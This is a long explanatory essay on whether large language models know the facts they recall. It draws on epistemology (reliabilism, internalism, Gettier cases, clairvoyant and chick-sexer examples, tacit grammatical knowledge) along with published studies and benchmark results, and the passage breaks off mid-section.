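# Whether language models know the facts they recall

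## What it would mean for a model to know a fact

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. When asked where the Eiffel Tower is, it answers that the tower is in Paris, even with no search engine or database attached. People usually say that the model knows where the tower is. Whether they are right is partly a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, and partly one for experimenters, who can examine what happens inside a model when it produces the answer.

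### Where the answer comes from

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Those numbers pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines and transforms them using the model's parameters (also called weights), which are numbers that stay the same from one question to the next. The intermediate numbers the model computes for a particular input are its activations. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next.

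A training program sets a model's parameters by running the model over an enormous quantity of text, comparing its prediction at each position with the token that actually came next, and adjusting the parameters slightly to give that token a higher probability. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, training looks for parameters θ that minimise the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ) over all positions t. Many texts place the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and parameters that favour "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" make this sum smaller, so the fact ends up in the parameters without anyone writing it there. An encoding is the physical form in which a model stores information, as patterns in its parameters and activations. Factual recall is producing a stored fact from the parameters, without looking it up.

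### The puzzle

The doubt about whether factual recall is knowledge fits into a short argument:

1. The model's parameters carry the information that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.
2. The model cannot read or describe the encoding that carries it.
3. Knowing something requires some grasp of what one holds.
4. So the model does not know that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

Someone can carry information without knowing it. For example, a courier might carry a sealed letter that states where the tower is, in a script she cannot read. If a model is related to its parameters as the courier is to the letter, then it does not know the facts stored in them. But a model, unlike the courier, can tell people where the tower is when they ask.

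*The Polite Liar* (2025), a paper on how training can produce deception-like output, comes close to this argument. It denies that models have knowledge in the way humans do, and says that they lack "representational awareness, beliefs, or intentional states". Lacking one of these does not imply lacking the others. A dog, for example, plausibly has beliefs about where its bowl is but no awareness of how its brain represents the bowl. The paper then sets aside the question of real knowledge and judges a model's statements by whether the system has evidence to warrant them. A statement that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday, made without access to tracking data, fails that test regardless of what happens inside the model. This is a workable way to check outputs, but it doesn't settle whether models know the facts they recall.

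### What "understanding the encoding" could mean

Much of the argument's pull comes from the word "grasp", which can stand for at least three things.

Knowing a stored fact might require any of three things. The first is format access, the ability to tell which parameters or which pattern of activations carries the fact. The second is a grasp of content. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, this means understanding that it concerns a tower and a city, and seeing that if it is true, the tower is in France and a visitor to Rome will not find it there. The third is a grasp of why the fact is true, or of what evidence supports it. Plato asked for something like this in the *Meno*. As Rebus Community's *The Analysis of Knowledge* recounts, Socrates counts a correct opinion as knowledge only when it is secured by an account of why it is true. Modern philosophers usually interpret that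 account as justification. Explanation and evidence are different, however, since a person who has stood under the Eiffel Tower has excellent evidence that it is in Paris but may have no idea why anyone built it there.

Format access and grasp of content come apart in both directions. A future neuroscientist might locate the exact pattern in a Finnish speaker's brain that stores some sentence, and not understand the sentence because she has no Finnish. The Finnish speaker understands the sentence and could not point to the pattern. So a system's failure to read its own encoding is no evidence, taken alone, that the content is lost on it. (Whether a model's stored symbols have any content, in the sense of being about the tower, is a further dispute, the one that John Searle's Chinese room made famous.)

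A claim that an encoding is opaque, meaning that it cannot simply be read, must also specify to whom it is opaque. The makers of a model can list every parameter exactly, but they lack a full translation from those numbers into facts and procedures. Interpretability research, which tries to find out what parameters and activations represent and do, supplies parts of that translation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that this research has uncovered internal organisation that can support something like the unifying side of understanding, though models also run several dissimilar mechanisms in parallel, which differs from how humans think. The encoding is therefore partly opaque to the makers, and becomes less so as the research advances.

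None of that affects whether the parameters are opaque to the model. If researchers finished the translation tomorrow and kept it to themselves, the model would be unchanged, and it would be odd if it started to know things that day. If they gave the model the translation as text, it would learn about its parameters from outside, much as a person learns about her brain from a neurology textbook. The puzzle's second premise is about opacity to the model, so headlines about "black boxes" that even their builders don't understand do not support it.

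### The parity reply

If the argument's third premise requires format access, then a person knows a fact only if she understands the code that stores it. By that standard, no human has ever known anything. A woman who remembers that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris stores this in some pattern of connections among her nerve cells. She cannot read or describe the pattern, and for most of history people had no idea that memory involved nerve cells. Almost nobody will accept that humans know nothing, so format access cannot be a condition on knowledge.

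Fred Dretske similarly wanted an account of knowledge that would at least allow "a frog, rat, ape, or my dog" to know things without the sophisticated intellectual operations that traditional theories involve. A theory that required knowers to know how they encode facts would exclude people as well as animals.

The reply removes one reason for denying that models know facts, but it gives no reason to think they do. A printed encyclopaedia cannot read its own encoding either, and sharing that limit with human brains does not make it a knower. A defender of the puzzle can also point out that people have some access to their own minds without reading the neural code. They can often tell whether they remember something or are guessing, and where they learned it. This objection is serious, but it is separate from the point about encodings and needs evidence about what models can and cannot report.

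With format access set aside, the question is what knowing requires beyond storing a truth and producing it on demand, and whether a language model meets that requirement. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) addresses nearly the same question, using the example of Paris as the capital of France. Budding answers that models can have tacit knowledge, a state that guides behaviour as knowledge would but that its possessor cannot state, though other answers require more for knowledge.

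### Truth, belief and justification

The standard starting point is that a subject S knows a proposition p if and only if p is true, S believes p, and S is justified in believing p. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, the people who first spelled out this analysis did so in the twentieth century, in order to attack it, so the idea that earlier philosophers accepted it for centuries, which philosophers often suppose, is something of a convenient fiction. Each of the three conditions still has wide support as necessary for knowledge.

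The truth condition raises no difficulty in the Eiffel Tower example, but the belief condition is harder to apply. Epistemologists usually mean outright belief, which is closer to being sure of something than to finding it probable, and it is not obvious what in a model would correspond to being sure. Some philosophers doubt that knowledge requires belief at all. In a 1966 example from Colin Radford, Albert takes a history quiz and correctly answers that Elizabeth I died in 1603, though he thinks he is guessing. He also gets most of the other questions right, so he evidently learned the answers at some point and retained them. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Others reply that he believes it tacitly, or that he does not know it.

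The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses, but a justified belief can still be true by luck. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a thirsty traveller who mistakes a mirage for water, walks to the spot, and happens to find water there under a rock. His belief that there was water there was true, and he had good reason for it, yet it seems wrong to say that he knew. Edmund Gettier made cases like this famous in 1963, and philosophers still haven't agreed on an extra condition that handles all of them.

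They disagree just as much about what justification is. Internalists tie it to what the believer can become aware of, such as her experiences and reasons. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, one that tends to yield true beliefs, whether or not the believer can tell. Beddor (2026) stresses in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* that this is a sharp break, because the reliability of a process depends on what the world is like, so the believer usually cannot check it "from the armchair". For example, eyesight would be unreliable in a world full of mirages, even though it would feel no different to the believer.

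When a model recalls the location of the Eiffel Tower, an internalist will ask what reasons it has access to, and may well find none, because the model has no memory of reading the texts that shaped its parameters. A reliabilist will ask only how often the process that produced the answer gets things right. However, a model may be very reliable on the locations of famous monuments and very unreliable on the birthplaces of minor poets, even though both tasks involve completing a sentence about where something is. Reliabilists call this the generality problem. Every belief comes from a process that fits many descriptions, some broad and some narrow, and whether the belief counts as knowledge can depend on the description chosen. Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge is one attempt to accommodate both views.

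Reliability without belief is also a weak standard for knowledge. Beddor borrows Richard Feldman's example of a thermometer so accurate that one might say it "knows" the temperature. The quotation marks show that the word is not meant quite literally, so a theory that puts a model in the same class as the thermometer gives little support to people who think that models know things.

Philosophers are far from agreeing on what justification and knowledge are. In a 2020 poll of academic philosophers, reported in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 50.5% accepted or leaned towards externalism about justification, the family of views that includes reliabilism, and 35.7% accepted or leaned towards internalism. On how to analyse knowledge, 23.6% chose justified true belief, 32.2% chose some other analysis, and 30.6% thought that no analysis is possible.

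Some epistemologists think "know" has a lightweight sense that requires only true belief. They point out that if a teacher asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, we naturally count the students who say "Vienna", without asking how they justify it. A model that says "Paris" plausibly has knowledge in this sense, provided it has beliefs. Most of those who accept the lightweight sense agree that there is also a stronger one, and the puzzle is about the stronger sense.

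### Five definitions fitted to language models

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five accounts of knowledge from philosophy and restated each as a condition that a language model could meet or fail. They were responding to researchers' habit of crediting a model with a fact whenever it fills in one blank correctly. This test is too loose, because a model can complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" and still name Hamburg when the wording changes.

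Their notion of belief is simple. M believes p if it assigns p high confidence relative to the alternatives, for instance to Paris over Lyon and Rome. They also define a stronger state, written belief⁺, with three requirements:

- M believes p;
- for every q that follows from p, M believes q;
- there is no q such that M believes q and q implies that p is false.

On the account called tb-knowledge, short for "true belief", a model M knows p if p is true and M believes⁺ p. It draws on Crispin Sartwell's argument that true belief is enough for knowledge, as long as a belief has to belong to a coherent system.

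For j-knowledge, p must be true, M must believe it in the weaker sense, and M or its inference must be "partially interpretable", which Fierro and colleagues treat as justification. They attribute the underlying view to Robert Nozick, which is a little misleading because he is best known for a different condition, sensitivity: if p were false, S would not believe it. Whether a model's belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris meets that condition seems to depend on how the belief came to be false. If the tower had always stood in Lyon, the training texts would have placed it there and the model would presumably answer Lyon, but if someone had moved it last week, the model would still answer Paris.

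G-knowledge is based on Timothy Williamson's view that knowledge is basic and can't be analysed into parts. Under this definition, a model M knows a proposition p if p is in its "knowledge bank". Fierro and colleagues recommend against using this definition. As far as they could tell, nobody had found a component of a model that holds knowledge separately from other memorised content, and if the whole model counts as the bank, then M knows everything it outputs, including errors.

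V-knowledge, which draws on Linda Zagzebski's virtue theory, requires that p is true, that M believes p, and that only truthfulness motivates the cause of that belief. Next-token training fits this definition poorly because it rewards the token that came next in the text, whether or not the text is true. Fierro and colleagues hoped that interpretability might at least separate recall from guessing. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, and much less whether its answer is true. That hope therefore looks reasonable, but a model's activations look like a poorer guide to truthfulness.

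The last definition, p-knowledge ("p" for prediction), draws on J. L. Austin. It relaxes tb-knowledge by requiring only that M probably believe the relevant consequences of the proposition p. In an appendix, Fierro and colleagues suggest a probability threshold of 0.95.

Fierro and colleagues show that the definitions can give different results for a single fact in a single model. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model answered correctly that they are, and added correctly that they have fur. When asked to explain step by step, it listed the features of mammals, matched them to the platypus, and reached the right conclusion, so Fierro and colleagues credit it with j-knowledge. But it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore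 fails the test for tb-knowledge, though it passes the one for p-knowledge on the grounds that "mammals do not lay eggs" holds most of the time.

The failure is weaker evidence against the model than it looks. Many people who know that platypuses lay eggs will still say that mammals don't, meaning it as a rule with exceptions, and Llama-3's own step-by-step explanation mentions monotremes, the mammals that do. The demand for belief in everything that follows from p is even stricter, since anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem. Taken literally, tb-knowledge faces the same parity reply as format access, because hardly any human would qualify. It is far more reasonable to require that the model use a fact in the obvious related cases, which is roughly p-knowledge.

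The pass on j-knowledge is also doubtful. A correct explanation shows that the model can produce a justification, but not that the justification had anything to do with the original answer. Another method that Fierro and colleagues allow, tracing an answer back to the training texts behind it, gives the reasons to researchers but not to the model. The definition therefore fails to distinguish between reasons that are opaque to the model's makers and reasons that are opaque to the model itself. An internalist would not accept reasons available only to researchers as justification for the model's belief.

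### What philosophers and computer scientists thought in 2024

Fierro and colleagues also asked 105 people about the definitions. Of these, 50.4% called themselves philosophers and 36.2% computer scientists. They rated each definition from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5, and "disagreed" means 1 or 2.

| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
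|---|---|---|
| tb-knowledge (coherent true belief) | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| j-knowledge (justified true belief) | 47% agreed, 33.9% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| g-knowledge (basic, unanalysable) | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| v-knowledge (intellectual virtue) | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| p-knowledge (correct predictions) | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The definition with the most support overall, v-knowledge, had no established test for models. Respondents may have rated p-knowledge low partly because the survey used the word "useful", which some may have taken to mean that all knowledge must serve a practical goal. For brevity, the survey also left out tb-knowledge's requirement to believe what follows from p, so respondents rated a looser version than the formal definition.

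When asked whether language models know anything now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. When asked whether models could know things in theory, 33% of the philosophers said no and 24% said yes, while 21% of the computer scientists said no and 55% said yes. Fierro and colleagues conclude that models have the potential to know "in some sense", which fits the computer scientists' answers much better than the philosophers'. They recruited a small sample through mailing lists and personal contacts, so the figures reflect what some interested academics thought about the models of 2024 and don't establish whether those models know anything or could.

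Whether knowledge should have the same definition for humans and non-humans bears directly on the parity reply. Among the philosophers, 33% wanted different definitions and 30% wanted the same one; among the computer scientists, the figures were 44% and 34%. Someone who wants a separate standard for machines can set aside the comparison with the human brain, but must then give a reason for the difference, and the model's inability to read its own encoding cannot be that reason.

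## People who are right without knowing how

Internalists and reliabilists disagree most sharply about people who get things right but can't say how. Epistemologists often discuss four examples: an examinee who thinks he is guessing, a worker who sorts newly hatched chicks, a clairvoyant, and a man with a thermometer in his head. None of them understands the process that produces their answers, and neither does a language model that recalls where the Eiffel Tower is. If some of them have knowledge anyway, then lacking that understanding doesn't rule out knowledge in a model.

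### The examinee

In Colin Radford's original paper, a quiz-taker named Jean correctly dates the death of Elizabeth I to 1603 while thinking that he is guessing. Jean feels certain that he knows no English history, and his right answers surprise him.

A reliabilist can say that Jean knows the date, provided he believes it at all, because he once learned it and memory usually preserves what people learn. Internalists have more trouble saying this, because Jean isn't aware of anything that favours 1603 over 1613. An internalist could count the buried memory as Jean's reason, but since he cannot find it when he looks, it is not very different from the reliable process that reliabilists appeal to.

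Radford himself argued that someone can know something without believing it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, tested whether ordinary people share his view. They asked passers-by at the University of Wisconsin at Madison to read a short story and answer a question about it. In the story closest to Radford's, a student called Kate has gone over the date of Elizabeth's death many times, and recited it to a friend a few hours before her exam. When the teacher announces that one minute remains, she panics, can't recall the date, and writes "1603" as a guess. Of thirty people asked whether Kate knew that Elizabeth died in 1603, 87% said yes. Of another thirty asked whether she believed it, only 37% said yes. Four other stories, including one about a husband who refuses to admit that his wife is having an affair, produced the same pattern. Across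 all five, 77% credited the character with knowledge and 41% with belief.

People might avoid saying "she believes it" when they could say the stronger "she knows it", so Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel tested a version in which Kate writes 1613 and there is no knowledge to report. Still, only 27% credited her with belief. Another of their results is harder for Radford's side to explain: 77% said Kate *thought* that Elizabeth died in 1603, and "think" is the everyday word for much of what philosophers call belief. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suspect that people took it to mean something like "guess".

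They explain Kate's case with Gilbert Ryle's idea that knowing is a capacity to get something right, whereas believing is a tendency. A person can have a capacity without the matching tendency, like a juggler who can keep six balls in the air but drops one on most attempts.

Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, reply that Kate does believe that Elizabeth died in 1603. They argue that knowledge requires only dispositional belief, meaning that the information is available to the person's mind whether or not she is consciously endorsing it. If knowledge required conscious endorsement, people would know almost nothing while asleep. On their view, Kate's panic masks her belief without removing it, just as packaging can keep a glass from breaking without making it less fragile. Rose and Schaffer redid the surveys in a way that brought out this sense of belief,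 and report that the results reversed. Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2012), in *God Knows (But does God Believe?)*, ran four more studies and reached a conclusion closer to Radford's. They argue that philosophers shouldn't assume by default that knowledge requires belief.

Rose and Schaffer agree with Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel that Kate knows the date, but they disagree over whether to call her state belief. If they are right that she knows it, knowing something doesn't require feeling sure of it, and a model without such feelings could still know where the Eiffel Tower is. Dispositional belief is also the kind of belief a model could most easily have, since it only requires information that is available to guide what the model does.

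### The chick sexer

Hatcheries want to know which chicks will grow into hens, but at a day old the two sexes look almost identical. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) reports that experts can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each chick's rear end for less than half a second. Yet according to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), the experts claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide.

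Philosophers often imagine a chick sexer who has no idea what she is responding to, or is wrong about it, and thinks, for example, that she is going by sight when she is really going by smell. Reliabilists conclude that she knows a chick is male, because her method nearly always gets it right. Internalists can agree that most real chick sexers know, but for another reason. A professional has had feedback on thousands of chicks, so she can reason that her hunches are nearly always right and her latest one probably is too, even without knowing where they come from. Reliabilists and internalists disagree only about a beginner who has just become reliable and has not yet found out.

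Biederman and Shiffrar's experiment makes real chick sexing look less mysterious than the philosophers' version. They showed 18 pictures of male and female chicks to people with no experience. Novices who received detailed instructions about what to look for improved significantly, as The Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday* recounts. So a teacher can describe at least part of the difference between the sexes. The experiment doesn't show that experts have these descriptions in mind when they work, and judging 18 photographs is very different from sorting 1,000 live chicks an hour. But if a chick sexer cannot say how she does it, the reason may be how she was trained rather than the skill itself.

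### The clairvoyant and the man with a thermometer in his head

Laurence BonJour introduced the example of Norman in a 1980 paper. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, but he has no track record to reason from and no evidence about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. He has no other evidence of where the President is.

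The simplest kind of reliabilism implies that Norman knows where the President is. BonJour thought this was plainly wrong. As far as Norman can tell, his belief is no better than a hunch, and he would be irrational to bet on it.

Alvin Goldman, reliabilism's leading defender, had proposed an extra condition in 1979 that can handle Norman's case. Under it, a belief is justified only if the believer had no other reliable process available that would have led him to give it up. If Norman had asked how anyone could know where the President is without looking, reading or being told, he would presumably have given up his belief. The condition lets reliabilism answer the example, but it requires believers to take some account of where their beliefs come from, which is a good part of what internalists wanted.

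In a thought experiment by Keith Lehrer (1990), a surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and causes him to have accurate thoughts about it. He accepts these thoughts without ever checking a thermometer, and one day he correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees. Lehrer concluded that Mr Truetemp doesn't know this, because he has no idea whether his thought is correct. An internalist will agree. A reliabilist can say either that he does know, or that the reliability belongs to the device and not to him.

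These verdicts rest on intuition, and Swain and colleagues argued in 2008 that intuitions about Mr Truetemp are too unstable to count as evidence against reliabilism. They asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that a man in his position knows the temperature. The average rating was 2.8 among people who read this story first, 2.4 among those who had just read about a chemist who plainly knew something, and 3.2 among those who had just read about a coin-tosser who plainly didn't. However, *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reports failed attempts to replicate this order effect. In a later experiment with 1,626 people, the averages for the three orders all fell between 3.4 and 3.7. A yes-or-no version did produce an order effect, but overall the evidence is against one.

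The wording of the story may matter more than what people read before it. In one version, a falling rock rewires the man's brain. When people read only that story and had to answer yes or no, 39% said he knew the temperature. In a separate experiment with a version close to Lehrer's own, 61% said he did. Lehrer's version mentions a surgeon who designed the device and states that the process is reliable. The public did not come close to agreeing in either case, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on Lehrer's verdict.

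A language model resembles Mr Truetemp more than it does the other three. Training gives it accurate dispositions but no memory of how it got them, and when it answers without a search engine, it has nothing to check them against. But its training texts also discuss language models, including how often they make things up, so a model is more like a Mr Truetemp who has read about people with devices in their heads and has some reason to think he is one of them.

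### Animal and reflective knowledge

Ernest Sosa tries to accommodate both sides by comparing a belief to an archer's shot, which can hit the target, can be skilful, and can hit because it is skilful. If one gust blows a skilful shot off course and a second blows it back, the shot hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill. Sosa calls a belief apt if it is true because of the believer's competence, and he calls apt belief animal knowledge. Reflective knowledge also requires the believer to have a justified view of her own competence or, in one of Sosa's formulations, an apt belief that her first belief is apt.

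On this account, a chick sexer has animal knowledge once her hunches are right through skill, and gains reflective knowledge once feedback has taught her that they are. Norman has at most animal knowledge, and only if his clairvoyance counts as a competence. BonJour's objection is then that Norman lacks reflective knowledge, which a reliabilist can accept.

An internalist may answer that animal knowledge is not really knowledge. One way to argue for this is through the KK principle, which holds that whoever knows something also knows that she knows it. If the principle is true, nobody could have animal knowledge while having no view at all of her own competence. Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), argues that it is false. His example is Mr Magoo, who looks at a distant tree and cannot judge its height to the nearest inch. Suppose that the tree is 666 inches tall, and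 consider four assumptions:

1. Magoo knows this about his eyesight: for any number n, if the tree is n + 1 inches tall, then he does not know that it isn't n inches tall.
2. Magoo knows that the tree isn't 0 inches tall.
3. If Magoo knows something, he knows that he knows it (the KK principle).
4. Magoo knows whatever he deduces from things that he knows.

Assumptions 2 and 3 imply that Magoo knows that he knows the tree isn't 0 inches tall. By assumption 1, he wouldn't know that it isn't 0 inches tall if it were 1 inch tall. He can therefore deduce that it isn't 1 inch tall, and by assumption 4 he then knows that it isn't. Repeating these steps shows that he knows it isn't 2 inches tall, and after 666 rounds, that he knows it isn't 666 inches tall. But it is 666 inches tall, and nobody can know something false. At least one assumption must therefore be false, and Williamson thinks it is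 the KK principle.

Defenders of the principle can instead give up assumption 1, or deny that knowledge survives several hundred deductions, since small risks of error could add up. Even if Williamson is right, his argument gives only limited support to the claim that models know the facts they recall. Magoo has quite a good idea of how well he can see, and loses track of what he knows only near the limits of his eyesight, whereas Norman and Mr Truetemp have no idea how reliable they are. Someone could accept Williamson's argument and still deny that Norman knows where the president is or that Mr Truetemp knows the temperature.

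### Whether models have only animal knowledge

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, uses Sosa's distinction to argue that models have animal knowledge at most. Hila grants that models learn patterns and generalise from them, which resembles animal knowledge. But reflective knowledge requires access to the reasons that make a belief well founded, such as the steps of a proof of Pythagoras's theorem, and Hila thinks models lack this access. On this view, models pass on the results of human reasoning, have contact with the facts only through data that humans control, and will repeat any errors in those data.

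This is a demanding standard for people too. Hila accepts that individuals can fully justify only a fraction of what they know and must rely on others for the rest, as commuters on a bridge rely on structural engineers. Few people who know that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris have checked. Hila asks them instead to evaluate the reliability of their sources. Someone who looked the tower up in an atlas may remember doing so and can consider whether atlases are reliable, while a model that recalls the fact cannot trace it to particular texts. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because most adults don't remember where they learned the fact either.

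Hila also says that neural networks "would require internal reflective access to their representations" to justify what they know. If this means access to the encoding, the parity reply applies again, because a student can follow a proof without knowing how her brain represents triangles. A model that writes out a proof, then finds and corrects a mistaken step, does at least outwardly what Hila admires in human reasoners. Hila's argument is therefore more convincing for isolated facts, where there is nothing to work through, than for things a model can prove.

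### Whether a model has evidence

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the far bolder view that ChatGPT has beliefs, goals and knowledge. One objection they consider is that a model knows nothing because it is cut off from the world and so has no evidence to justify its beliefs.

Part of their reply is that ChatGPT can usually give good reasons for what it says. When they asked whether the Velvet Underground influenced punk, it cited the band's distorted guitars, taboo subjects and do-it-yourself approach, along with some of the bands it inspired. As with Llama-3's explanation about the platypus, these reasons may have played no part in producing the original answer, but people are often mistaken about their own reasoning too. Reasons found later can still be good, so someone who believes something out of habit is better justified once she thinks of solid support for it.

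A model's evidence for a single recalled fact is harder to identify. If a user tells ChatGPT the colour of her car and then asks for it, the model's evidence is what she told it. But nobody in the conversation has told it that the capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar. Cappelen and Dever deny that the training texts told it this, because the model doesn't yet understand English during training, and a text can't tell anything to someone who doesn't understand it. Models also reject some claims that were in their training data and know some things that were not.

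Cappelen and Dever suggest that a model's evidence is its inclination to continue a text in a particular way. They compare this with the feeling that a sentence is ungrammatical. English speakers can tell at once that "the cat sat mat the on" is wrong, usually without a theory of why. They get this feeling from long exposure to the language, and they rightly treat it as evidence about grammar. ChatGPT's inclination to name Ulaanbaatar as Mongolia's capital likewise comes from long exposure to text, so perhaps it is evidence about Mongolia, much as eyesight gives people evidence. Cappelen and Dever allow that this may be evidence only in an extended sense of the word.

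The comparison with grammar is weaker than it looks. English speakers' feelings are a good guide to grammar because what counts as grammatical English depends largely on what they find acceptable, whereas the capital of Mongolia doesn't depend on what any model tends to output.

Norman is also a problem for this account. He was inclined to believe that the President was in New York, and if an inclination can be evidence for the person who has it, he had evidence too. Cappelen and Dever could accept this and say that Norman was justified, but few internalists would agree. Or they could reply that a model's inclinations tend to be right because they come from texts that people wrote about the real world. That reply is sensible, but it is reliabilist, and its strength depends on how often the inclinations are right.

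### How reliable factual recall is

SimpleQA is a test of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI released in 2024. Each question has one correct answer, and the test's makers chose questions that were difficult for GPT-4. OpenAI's 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares the results of two of the company's smaller models, working without web search. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%.

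The older model is very slightly more reliable if the process that matters is responding to questions, including by declining to answer, but the newer model is almost twice as reliable if the process is giving an answer. When it answered, the newer model was right about 46% of the time (22 out of every 48), against 24% for the older one. Both are far below the chick sexer's 98%. Larger models do considerably better on questions of this kind. In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions from the test.

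A woman who guesses wildly about minor poets can still know where the Eiffel Tower is. Likewise, it would be odd to conclude that a model doesn't know this because it does badly on obscure questions. So a reliabilist faces the generality problem again, and has to say which process produced the model's answer about the tower.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 100 about the locations of famous monuments and 900 about the birthplaces of minor poets. It gives 200 answers with high confidence, 95 about monuments and 105 about poets.

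| Process | Correct answers | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Answering any question | 368 of 1,000 | 37% |
| Answering a question about a monument | 98 of 100 | 98% |
| Answering a question about a poet | 270 of 900 | 30% |
| Answering anything confidently | 178 of 200 | 89% |
| Answering confidently about a monument | 94 of 95 | 99% |
| Answering confidently about a poet | 84 of 105 | 80% |

A confident, correct answer about where a poet was born is an example of four of these processes, which are right 37%, 30%, 89% and 80% of the time. If knowledge requires a process that is right at least 85% of the time, the same answer counts as knowledge when we describe the process as "answering anything confidently", but not when we describe it as "answering confidently about a poet".

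Describing the process more narrowly doesn't solve the problem by itself. The narrowest description covers only answering this one question on this one occasion, so the process is 100% reliable if the answer is right and 0% reliable if it is wrong. Every true belief would then count as justified, including lucky guesses.

Many reliabilists reply that the right description picks out the mechanism at work, as "seeing in good light" does for a person. For models, identifying that mechanism is partly a task for interpretability research. Cheang and colleagues found that a model's activations mostly reflect whether it is recalling something, which suggests that recall is a real mechanism, distinct from guessing. But a model can also recall a popular mistake that its training texts repeated thousands of times, so recall might be very reliable about monuments and much less reliable about who first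 said a famous quotation. A model's confidence would help separate correct recall from mistaken recall only if it rises and falls with accuracy, which requires separate evidence.

The Eiffel Tower answer counts as reliable under every description in the table that applies to it, except "answering any question", which is too broad to be a sensible standard for people either. So a reliabilist who thinks that models have beliefs should probably say that models know where the tower is, but may have no settled view about the poet.

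## Speakers who cannot state the grammar they use

English speakers agree that "she" can refer to Mary in "Mary thinks she is ill" but not in "She thinks Mary is ill". Few of them can say why. A pronoun can come before the name it stands for, as in "When she is ill, Mary stays at home", so the obvious guess, that it must come after the name, is wrong.

Like the chick sexer, these speakers judge reliably but can't explain how they do it. A reliabilist will therefore say that they know what the sentences can mean. Many linguists go further and say that speakers also know the rule behind their judgements. Such knowledge would be stored inside the speaker, so it is a closer comparison for a model's parameters than a reliable hunch is.

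### Chomsky's claim and Quine's challenge

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that every speaker has internalised a grammar, a finite system of rules that determines which of infinitely many strings of words are sentences of her language. She uses these rules to speak and to understand others, but knows them only tacitly. At about the same time, Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, made the more general point that "we can know more than we can tell", as when someone recognises a face in a crowd but cannot say how. Chomsky's claim is riskier than Polanyi's because it attributes particular rules to speakers, and a linguist who tries to write those rules down could get them wrong.

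Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, asked what could make one set of rules the speaker's own. He imagined two Danish schools that teach boys English from different grammar books, one old-fashioned and based on Latin, the other more streamlined. The two systems are extensionally equivalent, meaning they allow exactly the same sentences, and the boys all end up sounding alike. Every boy's speech *fits* both systems because both describe it correctly, just as a falling stone fits the law of falling bodies. But each system *guides* only the boys who learned it, since Quine thought that a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it.

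Chomsky needs an intermediate kind of rule, one that guides people who can't state it. Quine accepted that speakers have some unconscious habit of building sentences from parts, because nobody could learn infinitely many sentences one by one. But he doubted that a native speaker unconsciously favours one system of rules over another that produces exactly the same sentences.

One grammar might divide the sentence "Dogs chase cats" into "dogs" and "chase cats", and another into "dogs chase" and "cats". Quine argued that asking speakers which division is real won't help, because the question is unclear without a test for what counts as a real part of a sentence. Linguists don't yet have such a test, and neither do speakers. He allowed that other behaviour might settle the matter, such as which changes to a sentence people accept.

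Linguists do use evidence of this kind. In "Dogs chase cats, and foxes do too", the word "do" stands in for "chase cats", which suggests that "chase cats" is a unit. But "Dogs chase, and foxes avoid, cats" is also grammatical, which suggests that "dogs chase" is a unit.

Chomsky replied that linguists are in the same position as other scientists. Physicists also find that several theories fit their data, and they respond by looking for more data rather than concluding that none of the theories is true. King writes in *Quine and Chomsky* that most people think Chomsky answered Quine adequately. King disagrees and prefers the philosopher Michael Devitt's approach, which treats a grammar as a theory of the structure of sentences and leaves open how speakers process them.

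The comparison with physics seems to answer only half of Quine's challenge. It explains why linguists should look for further evidence, but Quine also asked what that evidence would be evidence of. Gareth Evans offered an answer to this second question.

### One hundred sentences

In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge*, Evans (1981) imagined a language with ten names, "a" to "j", and ten predicates, "F" to "O". Each sentence is a predicate followed by a name, so there are 100 sentences. The name "a" refers to John and "b" to Harry, while "F" means "is bald" and "G" means "is happy". "Fa" therefore means that John is bald.

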